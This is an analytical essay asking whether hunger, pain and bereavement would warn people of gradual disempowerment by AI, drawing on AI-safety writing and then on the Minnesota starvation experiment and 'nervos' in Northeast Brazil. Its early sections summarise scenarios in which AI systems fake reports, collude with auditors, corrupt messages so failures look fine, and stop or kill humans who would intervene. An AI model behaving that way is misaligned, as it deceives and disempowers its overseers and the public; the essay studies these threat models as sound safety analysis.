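# Hunger, pain and bereavement as warnings of gradual decline under AI

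## The argument that people would feel a decline no indicator could hide

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as artificial intelligence replaces human labour and judgement. The term comes from AI safety, the study of how advanced AI could do serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of that research concerns a faster scenario, in which an AI system outmanoeuvres its developers and seizes control. In gradual disempowerment, firms, governments and private people instead hand over one task after another because machines do the work better or more cheaply. Eventually, the institutions that used to serve people have little reason to do so.

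Some writers who fear gradual decline under AI expect it to look like success for a long time. Output would grow, reported crime would fall and surveys would find people satisfied, because AI systems had learned to improve those figures. A natural objection is that some losses, such as hunger or a brother's death, are hard-floor outcomes, which means that the people who suffer them feel them without any report or statistic. If AI-run economies and governments began to fail people badly, the argument goes, enough people would know it at first hand, whatever the published figures, and they would put a stop to it.

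### Decline behind good numbers

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want), described an early version of this fear in *What failure looks like* (2019). He distinguishes goals that can be measured quickly from goals that can't. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. There is no such test for helping Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because the answer depends on what kind of society she would help to create. Similarly, reducing reported crimes is easier to measure than preventing crime, and increasing a person's wealth on paper is easier to measure than increasing their control over resources. Machine learning works by trial and error on an enormous scale, so Christiano expects it to speed up progress on the easily measured goals far more than on the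 others.

For a while, the measurable goals are decent proxies for the real ones, but eventually pursuing them stops advancing what people care about. Police forces that set out to reduce complaints end up suppressing them and hiding their own failures. Advisers manipulate investors into thinking that their money has had an effect. People notice some of these problems and fix the measures, until the system becomes too complex for human reasoning to fix. The fixes themselves are then found by trial and error on some measurable target.

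In Christiano's account, many people have "a vague sense that something has gone wrong" and may push hard for reform, but their efforts are badly aimed. States that slow AI down fall behind economically and militarily. "Appear to be prosperous" is also one of the easily measured goals that the system is optimising for, so the system works to remove the most natural evidence of failure. People may never reach a consensus that things have gone wrong.

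He concedes that "people really will be getting richer for a while." If that wealth is partly real, then early on there is no shortage for people to feel as hunger. They are instead losing control over where their society is going, which they cannot feel physically.

In 2021 Christiano wrote a second, more detailed story, in which society handles AI more competently than he expected but the outcome is worse than he expected. He did not offer it as a forecast, and put it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on society's competence, the outcome and the difficulty of alignment. In the story, automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories. People can no longer judge a factory design, an investment or a defence plan on its merits, so they judge by results, and at first some of the results are fake. A financial adviser puts a client into a Ponzi scheme. A factory with no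 revenue colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as they can corrupt the messages coming out of it so that everything looks fine.

People fix each of these problems by penalising systems for frauds that come to light later, adding satellites and hundreds of cameras, and auditing the auditors. Nobody understands the treaties and regulations that keep the peace, but people know that the rules more or less work because they "can tell that no one is dying". They live in beautiful new homes and are healthier and happier in every way they can measure. Eventually the methods for detecting trouble fail completely, without any report showing it, and machines stop or kill the humans who would have intervened.

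For most of the story, people are fed, their friends are alive, and society avoids any course of action that its forecasts show leading to a visible catastrophe. The story is therefore not about a hidden famine, which would directly contradict the rejoinder. Felt harm limits what the systems may do, but while everything stays within that limit, the absence of felt harm doesn't show whether society is declining in other ways.

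Even the most basic reassurance in Christiano's story, that no one is dying, depends on the kind of information channel that fails at the end of the story. A woman can know directly that nobody in her family has died, but she has to rely on news, records and other people's accounts to conclude that nobody is dying in a country of several hundred million. This is an example of mediation, which means learning about one's own situation through metrics, reports, media or AI systems instead of by direct experience.

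### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Both of these stories depend on AI systems that chase the wrong target. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued that a similar decline could happen even if AI systems never coordinated to gain power and each did what its operator asked. Their argument starts from the premise that economies, cultures and states satisfy human wants fairly well, but not inherently. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without human labour and thought. A customer can reliably buy coffee because she can earn money by doing work that somebody else needs. Labour's share of American output has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century, so this dependence is easy to take for granted.

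If AI systems do the work instead, both sources of influence weaken. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI systems may follow existing bad incentives more effectively than people do, and that losing influence in one area weakens it in the others. A company that grows rich by replacing its workers can spend the money on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more of them. In the extreme case, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and "even basic self-preservation and sustenance may become unfeasible".

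The paper distinguishes two degrees of disempowerment, and the argument that people would feel the decline applies very differently to each. In relative disempowerment, people keep or increase their material comfort while their share of influence shrinks. Wages might fall towards zero as a share of national income while citizens live well on dividends or a basic income, and nobody goes hungry. Output grows quickly, but more and more of it consists of computing infrastructure and calculations that serve no human purpose, and humans make fewer and fewer of the decisions about it.

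In absolute disempowerment, people lose so much influence that they struggle to meet basic needs. AI systems might outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable even though the economy is richer than ever by standard measures.

People disagree about whether relative disempowerment is a harm. Kulveit and colleagues count it as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources to its chosen ends. Matthew Barnett, commenting under Kulveit's (2025) forum posting of *Gradual Disempowerment*, pointed out that groups often decline in relative power as economies grow. The aristocracy lost influence because of the industrial revolution, and few people now regard that as a bad thing. Either way, hunger and bereavement would not warn people of relative disempowerment, because a population could go through all of it without anyone starving or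 dying as a result.

Better statistics might detect a decline that existing ones miss. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking, among other things, AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, but these measures are hard to interpret. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* notes that people who use AI to write all of their code have not necessarily lost power in any important sense, and many would call it a gain. Hunger is appealing as a warning partly because nobody has to argue about what it means.

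The rejoinder therefore applies to absolute disempowerment, but the paper gives reason to doubt it even there. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that while necessities grow scarce, other goods could be abundant, such as virtual worlds full of AI characters or drugs that make it easy to dwell in pleasurable states of mind. That would be dampening, the weakening of a felt distress signal by drugs, sedation, habituation or comfort while its cause remains. People could be badly off but mind it less because the economy supplied these comforts very cheaply.

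### The politician who runs on hunger

Kulveit and colleagues ask in their summary whether humans would notice what is happening and coordinate to stop it. They answer "not necessarily," because pressures on each part of society spill over into the rest. Their answer explains why coordination might fail, but it hardly disputes that people would notice. A critic focused on whether people would notice in the comment thread under the paper on an online forum.

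The critic assumed that developers can mostly stop AI systems from lying outrageously and tampering with measurements, that AI systems do not get strong property rights before people are confident of their alignment, and that no world war breaks out. The critic was not certain of the first condition, and put the chance that AI systems capable of replacing humans would secretly scheme against them at perhaps 20 per cent, and the chance of egregious lying and tampering without any scheme at perhaps 10 per cent. Under these conditions, a few people might gather an alarming amount of power. The critic found it much harder to see how *everyone* would lose power, since politicians could still change a system with obviously bad consequences, such as terrible material conditions.

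One of the paper's co-authors replied that this is not quite true even now. Some politicians already leave in place systems that produce terrible material conditions for citizens, partly because of bad incentives within parties, between parties and between states. The mechanisms that keep countries friendly to their citizens seemed fragile and contingent to the co-author, who thought a decline might not be corrected even if it were obviously bad.

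The critic was not persuaded and replied with what is probably the best form of the objection. The critic asked what would stop a politician from winning by saying that "everyone is starving while we build gold statues" to AI gods, and proposing to end the building. The critic also asked for a simple story, even a caricature, in which every step is plausible and the last humans still slowly starve.

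The argument is strong because it assumes little. Even if machines made most of the media, nobody could understand the economy and most human labour were worthless, it would need only voters who know that they are hungry and a candidate who wants office. Nobody has to be especially wise or public-spirited, because the candidate has a selfish reason to say what everybody feels. The argument also shifts the burden of proof to pessimists, who can't just reply "incentives" but have to name a specific incentive stronger than winning an election.

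Another commenter gave a different answer, that obvious badness might be a lagging indicator, appearing only after the change it indicates. The commenter was talking about persuasion. If AI-generated content gradually shapes people's preferences, their ability to recognise and resist the manipulation could shrink before the situation becomes critical. The point does not automatically apply to hunger, because starving people know they are starving. Anyone extending it to hunger has to explain what else people have lost by the time they become hungry.

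The same commenter brought up climate change, where detailed scientific warnings have not led to action on the scale of the problem. The critic found the scientific reports less gloomy, and asked why the world is so prosperous if coordination is so difficult. No one in the thread settled that question, which is a fair one.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post from August 2025, makes a separate version of the rejoinder. It argues that by the time the danger of an AI takeover or a coup becomes apparent, it may be too late to respond, whereas a gradual decline gives people time to study it as it unfolds and to use powerful AI to deal with it. It adds that if absolute disempowerment ever reached every human being, all of them would have an enormous incentive to fix it.

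That seems right, but people also need the power to act, and in this scenario those with the strongest incentive are by definition those with the least power. According to the post, it is also much more plausible that some humans (owners of capital, officials, heads of AI companies) stay powerful while the rest do not, and the powerful would not be hungry. So the claim that everyone would have an incentive to act is strongest in the outcome that is, by the post's account, least likely.

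A mechanism that the post describes in passing is perhaps more interesting. People whom AI products exploit will visibly do badly and lose status, and their neighbours will see this without needing statistics and copy the people who are flourishing. The post does not claim that this is decisive. Its attempt at the most convincing case for the opposite side describes people who increasingly prefer AI systems that downplay the danger, and who hear warnings as attacks on their status.

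### From a felt harm to its correction

A person who touches a hot stove feels the pain and can pull their hand away almost at once. In a society, one person suffers, someone else might work out why, and a third has the power to do something about it. There are at least four steps between a harm and its correction, and the argument that people would feel a decline tends to treat them as one.

People have to feel the harm. This is the step that the rejoinder is surest of, and dampening is the main threat to it.

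The next step is pooling, which means combining many people's separate experiences to reveal a general change. A household that cannot afford food knows it, but may well conclude that it has been unlucky or has managed its money badly. The candidate with the starvation message depends on pooling twice, first to learn that the message would work and then to get it heard. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to get more of their news, advice and company from AI systems, and these are some of the main ways people currently learn that others are in the same position.

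Attribution means tracing a hardship people feel to the system or decision that caused it. People can't tell from hunger alone why bread is expensive. The cause might be a drought, a tax, a landlord or a data centre bidding up the price of electricity. Reform fails at this step in Christiano's first story, where people sense that something is wrong but push for the wrong changes. Attribution is also a weak point in the critic's example, since a politician can win an election by campaigning on hunger, yet blame the wrong culprit and leave the real cause in place.

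Finally, people need leverage, the power to force a correction through votes, labour, taxes, courts, protest or revolt. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued that ordinary people's sway comes down to the question "what are you going to do about it, punk?", and that their answers are strikes, votes, rebellion and not being around to do the work. Each of those loses force if AI systems can do the work. States heed their people partly because they need them, and rentier states, which live on revenues such as oil more than on taxing their citizens, already need them less. Revolution has been the last resort, but Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it exerted any pressure.

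The rejoinder needs all four of these because strength at one step does not make up for absence at another. Intense hunger does not give people a vote they lack, and a free press is of little use to people who blame themselves. Leverage can bring relief without attribution, since a government frightened by bread riots may hand out bread before anyone has worked out what went wrong. But it cannot be relied on to end the cause, and if the cause persists, the rioters will have to succeed again next year, possibly with fewer means.

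Many past cases of hunger, pain and bereavement test these steps, with very uneven results. The ten cases below run from a starvation experiment in Minnesota to the Irish famine of the 1840s, and the same four questions apply to each: whether people felt the harm, saw that it was general, found its cause, and could still force a correction.

All four steps also have to happen in time. The correction lag is the time from the first felt harm to the end of its cause. In most human disasters, a long lag means more suffering but leaves a later correction possible. Under gradual disempowerment, it might not. Mowshowitz separates the point at which people die from an earlier point at which humanity is "drawing dead", a poker term for a hand that cannot win whatever cards come next. He quotes an estimate by the researcher known as Davidad, who put an irrecoverable loss of control one to five years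 away and human extinction ten to twenty. On those figures, extinction would come five to nineteen years after the last chance to prevent it. These are one person's guesses from early 2025, but the argument depends on the order of the two events more than on the exact numbers, because a warning felt after the point of no return comes too late to prevent extinction.

Wealth could make these warnings come even later. Mowshowitz remarks that present systems have a large surplus to squander and get by even when they do a terrible job. A rich society can decline a long way before anyone goes hungry. That protects people, but it also means they could lose a great deal of influence before the first hard-floor outcome, such as hunger. Christiano similarly suggests that a society that is good at catching small failures early may never have the medium-sized accidents that would have shocked it into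 a larger response.

However, the decline would probably not reach everyone at once. Kulveit and colleagues expect absolute disempowerment to come "gradually and unevenly", first as rising prices for the goods that take the most resources to produce. This strengthens the rejoinder considerably, because some people would go hungry while others still had jobs, votes and money, and the early sufferers could serve as a warning to the rest. But the people with leverage would only hear about the hunger, from the news, official figures or an AI system they had asked, so it could be hidden from them as easily as any other harm.

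## The Minnesota starvation experiment: what hunger signals and what it does to the hungry

People plainly feel hunger, so the first of the four steps seems to hold. It is less obvious how closely hunger tracks what a person lacks, or what people do after months of it. The most detailed controlled evidence comes from an experiment on 36 young men in Minneapolis that began in November 1944. The physiologist Ancel Keys and his colleagues at the University of Minnesota half-starved the men under medical supervision to learn how relief workers should feed hungry people in Europe after the war.

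### What the volunteers ate and what they lost

The men were conscientious objectors doing civilian service. *Experimental Starvation in Man* (Keys, Brozek and colleagues, 1945), a preliminary report, describes three phases. For three months the men ate normally while the researchers took baseline measurements. For the next six months they lived on a semi-starvation diet meant to resemble that of a European famine, made up of bread, potatoes, cereals, turnips and cabbage, with token amounts of meat and dairy. Each man had his own target for weight loss, and every week the researchers adjusted his portions of bread and potatoes to keep him on course. The last phase was refeeding.

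The men's energy intake roughly halved. The preliminary report gave 3,150 kilocalories a day before semi-starvation and 1,755 during it. *Modeling transitions in body composition* (Hargrove, Heinz and Heinz, 2008) reanalysed the experiment's published data and gave a steeper drop, from 3,492 at the end of the control period to 1,621 in the first twelve weeks of semi-starvation and 1,514 in the next twelve. The men had to walk 22 miles a week throughout.

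Thirty-four of them finished the six months, having lost 16.8 kg on average, or 24 per cent of their body weight. Their grip weakened by about 30 per cent. Before semi-starvation they could run on the treadmill for a little over four minutes, but by the end they were exhausted after 52 seconds. They had lost more tissue than their weight loss showed, because starving bodies retain water. Keys and colleagues estimated that the men carried about 6.5 kg of excess fluid and had lost about 41 per cent of their tissue other than fat, bone and blood.

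The men's hunger grew worse throughout the six months. Tiredness was the only complaint they made more often and rated as more intense. They became preoccupied with food. Sharman Apt Russell's *The Hunger Experiment* (2005) recounts that they licked their plates and spent hours on cookbooks and restaurant menus, and that some planned to become restaurant owners. They grew irritable over small things, lost interest in sex, and withdrew from one another, finding company "too much trouble". Their scores for depression, hysteria and hypochondria on a standard personality test rose sharply, in many cases as high as those of psychiatric patients.

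The men knew they were hungry, but their sense of how badly, and in what way, starvation was affecting them was much less reliable. They believed their minds had deteriorated, but tests of memory, reasoning and arithmetic showed hardly any change. Keys and colleagues concluded that the men had kept their mental ability but lost the will to use it. According to Science Norway's *80 years since the famous experiment*, some of the men did not think they were particularly underweight, although they could see that the others were.

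### How a shortage of energy becomes hunger

Keys and his colleagues could measure hunger's effects on the men but not two of the main hormones that regulate hunger, which biologists identified only in the 1990s. The faster of the two, ghrelin, comes from the stomach, which releases more of it during a fast and less after a meal. Ghrelin reaches the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, where it activates nerve cells called AgRP neurons. According to *Hormonal Gut–Brain Signaling for the Treatment of Obesity*, it also seems to act through the vagus nerve, which connects the gut and the brain.

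A slower signal comes from body fat. Fat cells release leptin roughly in proportion to how much fat a person has, and leptin, like insulin, normally inhibits the AgRP neurons. As a person loses fat, leptin falls and inhibits these neurons less, so low leptin and high ghrelin both make them more active. The active neurons increase the drive to eat and reduce the energy the body spends. According to *Treatment of Acquired Hypothalamic Obesity*, part of this reduction comes from lower activity in brown fat, a tissue that burns fuel for heat.

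When researchers used light to switch on AgRP neurons in mice with unlimited food, the mice performed a sequence of actions that had previously earned them a reward only when they were fasting. Destroying these neurons in adult animals leads to weight loss and starvation. According to *Ghrelin signalling in AgRP neurons links metabolic state to the sensory regulation*, a review of this work, signs of available food quieten the neurons, but they stay quiet after a meal only if feedback from the gut confirms that the animal has eaten. So hunger and a shortage of energy normally occur together, but an animal can have one without the other.

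The men's resting energy use fell from 1,608 to 994 kilocalories a day. It is unclear how much of this fall came from the body actively saving energy. In 1945 Keys and colleagues thought the fall roughly matched the loss of living tissue, since a smaller body needs less fuel. Hargrove and colleagues calculated that the men's remaining fat-free mass should have needed about 1,486 kilocalories, so most of the fall came from the remaining tissue using less energy than expected. Unlike living tissue, fat-free mass includes the water the men retained, which uses no energy, so this second calculation probably overstates the saving.

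By the end, the men's weight had nearly stopped falling, although they were eating less than half of what they used to eat. Anyone who watched only the weekly change in weight would have concluded that the situation was stabilising, but the men were colder, weaker and hungrier than ever. On this point, the rejoinder is right that direct experience can expose a misleading indicator.

### Shortages that do not feel like hunger

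AgRP neurons respond to energy, and a diet can supply plenty of energy while lacking iron, iodine or vitamin A. Nutritionists call this hidden hunger, and *Beyond Calories* notes that a person who has it may show no sign of starvation. The harm can be permanent. Vitamin A deficiency is a leading preventable cause of childhood blindness in poorer countries, and iron-deficiency anaemia stunts physical and cognitive development, according to *Feeding the Future*. Too little iodine during pregnancy can impair a child's brain for life.

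These shortages are very common. *Impact of large-scale food fortification programmes on micronutrient inadequacies* reports that about 372 million preschool children and 1.2 billion women of reproductive age lack at least one of iron, zinc, folate and vitamin A. It also cites a 2024 estimate that 68 per cent of the world's people consume too little iodine and 65 per cent too little iron, but these figures exclude nutrients added in processing, such as the iodine in salt, and could well be too high. *Prevalence and Determinants of Stunting-Anemia and Wasting-Anemia Comorbidities and Micronutrient Deficiencies* pooled existing studies of children under five in the least-developed countries and found iodine deficiency in 43 per cent, iron-deficiency anaemia in 19 per cent and vitamin A deficiency in 16 per cent.

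People do feel some effects of a micronutrient shortage. Anaemia makes them tired, and parents notice when a child is going blind. But tiredness has many causes and does not come with a craving for iron-rich food, so people do not trace it to the shortage, and by the time a child's sight is failing, the damage may already be permanent. Somebody has to test blood or survey diets to find the shortage, and then a government can have the missing nutrient added to salt or flour. Statistics reveal harm that people would miss from experience alone, but where nobody has collected the data, as for many micronutrients and many groups of people, no one knows how large the harm is.

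If a decline left people with cheap, filling but nutritionally inadequate food, they and their children could lose a good deal of their health without going hungry. Such a decline would therefore be a poor test of whether people notice absolute disempowerment.

### Whether hunger can be masked

When people are short of calories, false information is less likely to mask their hunger than changes to the body are. The volunteers tried to trick their appetites by watering down their food to make it last and drinking a lot of tea and coffee. One man chewed about 40 packs of gum a day. None of this worked for long, which fits later findings that fullness depends on signals from the gut. Since the men couldn't trick their own appetites for long, a favorable report on national nutrition probably couldn't have done so either.

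However, severe starvation can by itself dull part of the sensation of hunger. When Keys and his colleagues published their full results in 1950, Time's *Medicine: Hungry Men* reported their finding that stomach pangs are severe in semi-starvation, usually disappear in acute starvation, and can get worse when refeeding begins. Pangs are only one component of hunger, and people without stomachs still feel a drive to eat. But these findings mean that the intensity of the pain is not a good guide to the danger.

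GLP-1 medicines such as semaglutide can do much more. They imitate a hormone that the gut releases after a meal. In trials, people taking semaglutide reported less hunger than people taking a placebo, and ate less when offered as much food as they liked. Millions of people now take these medicines, mostly for diabetes or obesity, and the benefits are substantial. Their hunger did not signal a shortage that anyone needed to correct, so it would be unfair to say the treatment hides a harm.

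People losing weight on the medicines take in less energy than they use, often for months, yet feel less hungry than before. A drug can thus separate hunger from the energy deficit in people, much as manipulating AgRP neurons does in mice. Researchers have also proposed another possible treatment for obesity, a peptide made by the liver that blocks ghrelin's receptor.

An appetite suppressant could not fully hide a real food shortage. It supplies no calories, so a starving person who took one would still waste away, and their family would see it happen. People also generally know that they are taking a medicine and why. It is more worrying when a doctor or patient mistakes hunger for an illness and treats that instead, as happened when hungry people in Northeast Brazil were given tranquillisers.

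### Whether hungry people act

A politician who campaigns on hunger needs the hungry to act, if only by voting. The men in the Minnesota experiment became less and less inclined to do anything. Toward the end of semi-starvation, they skipped chores or did them carelessly. They also let their courses in languages, politics and relief work lapse. These had taken up about 25 hours a week and mattered to the men because most hoped to help in Europe. Many reported urges to violence, but Keys and colleagues wrote that self-control and apathy kept them from acting on these urges.

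The men did act individually to get food. One stole raw rutabagas. Another rooted through garbage cans and hid this from the researchers. These attempts often ended in shame, and they put no pressure on the people who set the diet.

In their 1950 book, which *Time* quoted, Keys and his co-authors wrote that minor hunger breeds riot and rebellion but "real starvation makes for relative tractability", because weakness and lethargy deter people from strong action. If that is right, hungry people are most likely to force a correction early, when their suffering is still moderate and easier for others to dismiss. They become less able to do so as the evidence becomes overwhelming.

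Refeeding seems to bear this out. The researchers divided the remaining 32 men into four groups and, for six weeks, gave them on average 400, 800, 1,200 or 1,600 more kilocalories a day than before. By the sixth week almost all of them were openly rebelling. They questioned the researchers' motives and competence, and rejected the rule against going into town without a companion so firmly that the researchers dropped it. Russell connects this with the men's returning energy, and notes that aid workers in refeeding camps after the war saw apathetic people turn similarly aggressive.

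Disappointment could also account for much of the revolt. The men had looked forward to the end of semi-starvation for months, but the extra food was meagre. Those in the lowest group had regained only 0.3 per cent of their lost weight after six weeks. American RadioWorks, a public radio documentary series that interviewed several of the men decades later, describes refeeding as psychologically the hardest phase for most of them. In the third week of refeeding, Sam Legg, one of the volunteers, chopped off three of his fingers with an axe, and fifty years later he still would not say whether he had meant to. The researchers reported no link between how many calories the men received and how much they rebelled, so the experiment can't separate the effect of disappointment from that of recovered strength.

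Starving people are not always docile. *Does Hunger Contribute to Socioeconomic Gradients in Behavior?* emphasises the volunteers' impulsiveness and anger, and points out that social disorder of all kinds increases in real famines. This is a fair correction to Keys. But disorder does little to establish why food is short, which takes patience and an interest in things other than the next meal. The volunteers had agreed to starve to help victims of the war, yet when news of Japan's surrender interrupted a meal, they went on eating. Jay Garner recalled that they did not care whether the war was over as long as they got their food.

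Voting takes far less energy than a strike or an uprising, so people made apathetic by hunger might still vote, which is the only leverage the critic's hungry electorate relies on. The experiment didn't test this, because its volunteers had nothing to vote on. They had also consented to the diet and promised to complete it, so their failure to revolt during semi-starvation is weak evidence about people who never agreed to go hungry.

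The group was also unusual in that all 36 were white men aged 20 to 33 with at least a year of college, chosen from more than a hundred volunteers for their health and steadiness. They had warm beds, clean water and doctors. Some prisoners in the Nazi camps, by contrast, had lived on 400 to 800 kilocalories a day or less, according to *One Page in the History of Starvation and Refeeding*. Prisoners also lived in terror, and many had seen their families die. Doctors who had treated starving people in the Netherlands and the liberated camps thought the volunteers' physical condition was strikingly similar to their patients', so the bodily findings probably apply to other starving people. The findings on behaviour are harder to generalise, because harsher starvation might produce deeper apathy, while a hungry child at home might drive a parent to take risks that no volunteer had reason to take.

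The largest difference is in what the men knew. They lived together and ate the same few foods, so each could see that the others were hungry too. They knew who had cut their rations and why. "Above all," one of them, Jim Graham, remembered, "we knew it would be over on a certain date." A hungry public has to pool its members' experiences and work out the cause for itself. The men already knew these things because of how the experiment was set up, and they still struggled to care about much besides food.

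## Northeast Brazil: hunger treated as nerves, and a dispute about grief

In the sugar-growing part of Northeast Brazil, people who went hungry for years often described their weakness and trembling as *nervos* (nerves) and took tranquillisers and tonics for it. The Minnesota volunteers, by contrast, knew why they felt weak, because they had agreed to the diet. The anthropologist Nancy Scheper-Hughes argued in *The madness of hunger* (1990) that diagnosing hunger as nerves turned a shortage of food into a private illness and helped to keep hungry people quiet.

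Scheper-Hughes first lived in Alto do Cruzeiro, a hillside shantytown in the state of Pernambuco, from 1964 to 1966, as a health worker with the Peace Corps, the American government's volunteer programme. She went back in the 1980s as an anthropologist. The residents cut cane, washed clothes or cleaned houses for richer families in the town below. Hunger was constant among the cane workers, whereas in the dry interior it came and went with the droughts. In the town's death register, Scheper-Hughes found an entry for Luiza Alves da Conceição, who died in 1985, aged 33, of dehydration and starvation, with a note by the clerk that she was illiterate and did not vote.

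### From trembling to tranquillisers

Hunger causes trembling, chills, dizziness, exhaustion and fits of anger or weeping, as well as a desire to eat. Dona Teresa, a resident, told Scheper-Hughes that her husband had come home from work with his knees shaking, too tired to swallow more than a few mouthfuls of dinner. She said he was having a nervous crisis, as he usually did towards the end of the week, when there was nothing to eat.

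*Nervos* is a folk illness, a name ordinary people give to a very broad group of complaints. The women of the Alto spoke of fear nerves, overwork nerves, and anger nerves, which came from silently enduring an employer's insults. Sebastiana, who had washed clothes for almost 60 years, shook until she fell over. "My illness is really just my life," she said. Almost any bodily effect of hunger could be mistaken for nerves.

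People still knew they were hungry. Dona Teresa knew there was no food, and mothers said their children were nervous *because* they were hungry. But Scheper-Hughes thought that, over two decades, people had come to see themselves mainly as nervous and only secondarily as hungry.

They took the complaint to clinics, pharmacies and the municipal dispensary, and asked for something to make them strong and lively. They came away with vitamins, tonics, antibiotics, painkillers and sleeping pills, sometimes for free. Tranquillisers and sleeping pills could calm the shaking and sleeplessness, which is the simplest form of dampening. Tonics were supposed to give strength but did not supply a meal. Some people took medicines while going without staple foods.

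Scheper-Hughes asked why the town's leading families, if they wanted to win loyalty, did not hand out food. She answered that their power came from the same plantations that had produced the hunger, so admitting to it would have been close to political suicide. If hungry people were treated as sick, they needed a prescription and had no grievance against an employer. Doctors, politicians and patients all went along with the diagnosis, in what she called collective bad faith. She did not describe it as a plot.

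The patients also had a reason to describe their hunger as nerves. Brazil was just emerging from more than twenty years of military rule, and protest was still dangerous, while complaining of bad nerves was safe. If Scheper-Hughes is right, the patients' lack of leverage came first and distorted how they explained their symptoms. They could do nothing about wages or the price of meat, so they had good reason to describe their trouble as something a pharmacist could treat.

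### Nerves among coffee farmers

Rozemberg's *O consumo de calmantes e o "problema de nervos" entre lavradores* (1994) reports how common complaints of nerves were in a different part of the country, the south-eastern state of Espírito Santo. The study covered 25 small coffee-growing settlements with 579 homes. An interviewer called at every sixth home and asked an adult whether anyone in the family had had a health problem in the previous 48 hours. Nerves came up in 28 of the 93 interviews (30 per cent) and affected 34 people, 18 per cent of all those described as ill. The abstract of a later article in English, Rozemberg and Manderson's *"Nerves" and Tranquilizer Use in Rural Brazil* (1998), gives 30 per cent as the share of all reports of illness, which seems to confuse interviews with illnesses.

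Of the 34 people with nerves, 30 (88 per cent) regularly took at least one psychotropic (mind-acting) drug. Most of these drugs were tranquillisers such as Valium. About two-thirds took something every day, and nearly half said without being asked that they depended on it or suffered when they ran out. In more than half of the accounts, people mentioned their medicine when describing the problem, and often they talked about the medicine instead of the problem. One man sent for a polystyrene box full of empty packets and said he had already thrown away about two more like it. The municipality had no psychiatrist, so patients got a first prescription elsewhere and then renewed it with whichever doctor visited their village. Some pharmacists sold the drugs without a prescription.

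The 88 per cent describes people whose families thought of them as ill with nerves, and families are more likely to think of someone who takes a pill every night. The survey doesn't show what share of all the tired or anxious farmers took tranquillisers. It also provides little evidence about hunger, since these families grew maize, beans and rice to eat, and Rozemberg did not present hunger as the source of their nerves. So a complaint of nerves is weak evidence that somebody is short of food, and it could have other bodily causes. Levigard and Rozemberg later studied whether health workers in another farming district connected complaints of nervousness with pesticide poisoning.

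The interviewer had not asked the farmers about causes, but work came up in 11 of the 34 accounts, mostly too much of it. A woman who had taken Valium for 12 years said that people worked in the fields like donkeys and had to live on medicine to bear it. A man of 49, who was taking a tranquilliser, blamed worries about crops and livestock, and then changes of government. A recent government had frozen bank deposits for two years, when many coffee families lived on the interest between harvests. He said people nearby had killed themselves over the freeze.

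Rozemberg concluded that tranquillisers were silencing social questions about the ruin of small farmers. The testimony supports a narrower claim, that people on these drugs could still say what was wrong with their lives, and sometimes name the policy responsible, but were saying so in a health survey and taking their problems to a doctor. We don't know whether they would have protested without the pills, because Rozemberg had no comparison group of similar farmers who went without.

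### The strikes that the hungry did hold

The evidence that medicine kept the poor of the Alto from protesting is also thin. Sigaud (2012), in *"Hambre" y comportamientos sociales*, a critical review first published in 1995, pointed out that the cane workers of Pernambuco did protest. Their unions mobilised every year throughout the 1980s for collective contracts on pay and working conditions, using strikes, lawsuits and encampments. Scheper-Hughes's book *Death Without Weeping* (1992) barely mentions the unions, although she recorded a consultant in a restaurant complaining about the constant threat of strikes. In a chapter on nerves, she wrote that rural workers saw themselves as sick rather than exploited. According to Sigaud, none of the people Scheper-Hughes quoted in support were rural workers at the time, and only two ever had been.

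Fear of the repression people had witnessed was also a simpler explanation than tranquillisers for whatever silence Scheper-Hughes found. Cane workers had organised in large numbers in the 1950s and early 1960s, first through associations called Peasant Leagues and then through unions. After the army took power in 1964, it broke up the Leagues, jailed many of their leaders, and tortured or killed some of them.

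Perhaps nerves became common mainly among residents who had no union, such as laundrywomen and maids. That would reconcile the two accounts, but neither scholar tested it. Scheper-Hughes spent 14 months on the Alto between 1982 and 1989 and learned how people talked about their bodies and what they brought home from the pharmacy, which a survey of food supplies would have missed. But fieldwork in one neighbourhood, without a comparison group, cannot show how many people with nerves were hungry or how they would have behaved without a diagnosis. Her claim that nerves *replaced* an angrier way of talking about hunger is even harder to check, because her evidence for the earlier period comes from her time as a young volunteer, before she trained as an anthropologist.

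Sigaud objected more generally to treating hunger as a direct cause of political behaviour. She cited the historian E. P. Thompson, who found that English crowds in the eighteenth century rioted over food when they believed that somebody had broken the customary rules for selling it. Charles Tilly similarly found that reactions to scarcity elsewhere in Europe depended on what officials, millers and bakers did with the stocks. A politician who campaigns on hunger therefore needs hungry voters to believe that someone is to blame for it, but a diagnosis of weak nerves places the cause only in the patient.

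### Mothers who did not weep

Bereavement seems much harder to misname than hunger, because a woman whose baby has died knows it, and no clinic can persuade her that she has some other problem. But Scheper-Hughes thought that babies died so often on the Alto that many mothers hardly mourned them.

Infant mortality in the Northeast was 97.1 per 1,000 births in 1980, and Scheper-Hughes described children's funerals on the Alto as an almost daily event. In *(M)Other Love*, a chapter of *Death Without Weeping*, she argued that mothers responded by delaying their attachment. They thought of a newborn as a visitor who might not stay, and loved the child fully only once it seemed likely to live. They also distinguished babies who would thrive from babies who seemed to want to die, and some of the latter died of neglect. As a health worker, she could often save an infant from diarrhoea with sugar,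 salt and water, but would then find it dead by her next visit. Eventually she learned to ask mothers whether they wanted the child saved.

Some psychologists would say that such women must be repressing their grief or numbed by shock, but Scheper-Hughes wrote that "it was indifference, not numbing or shock, that I often observed." She meant that the women's love for their children followed a different course, not that they lacked it. The publisher, University of California Press, is blunter in its description of the book, calling mother love as usually understood "something of a bourgeois myth".

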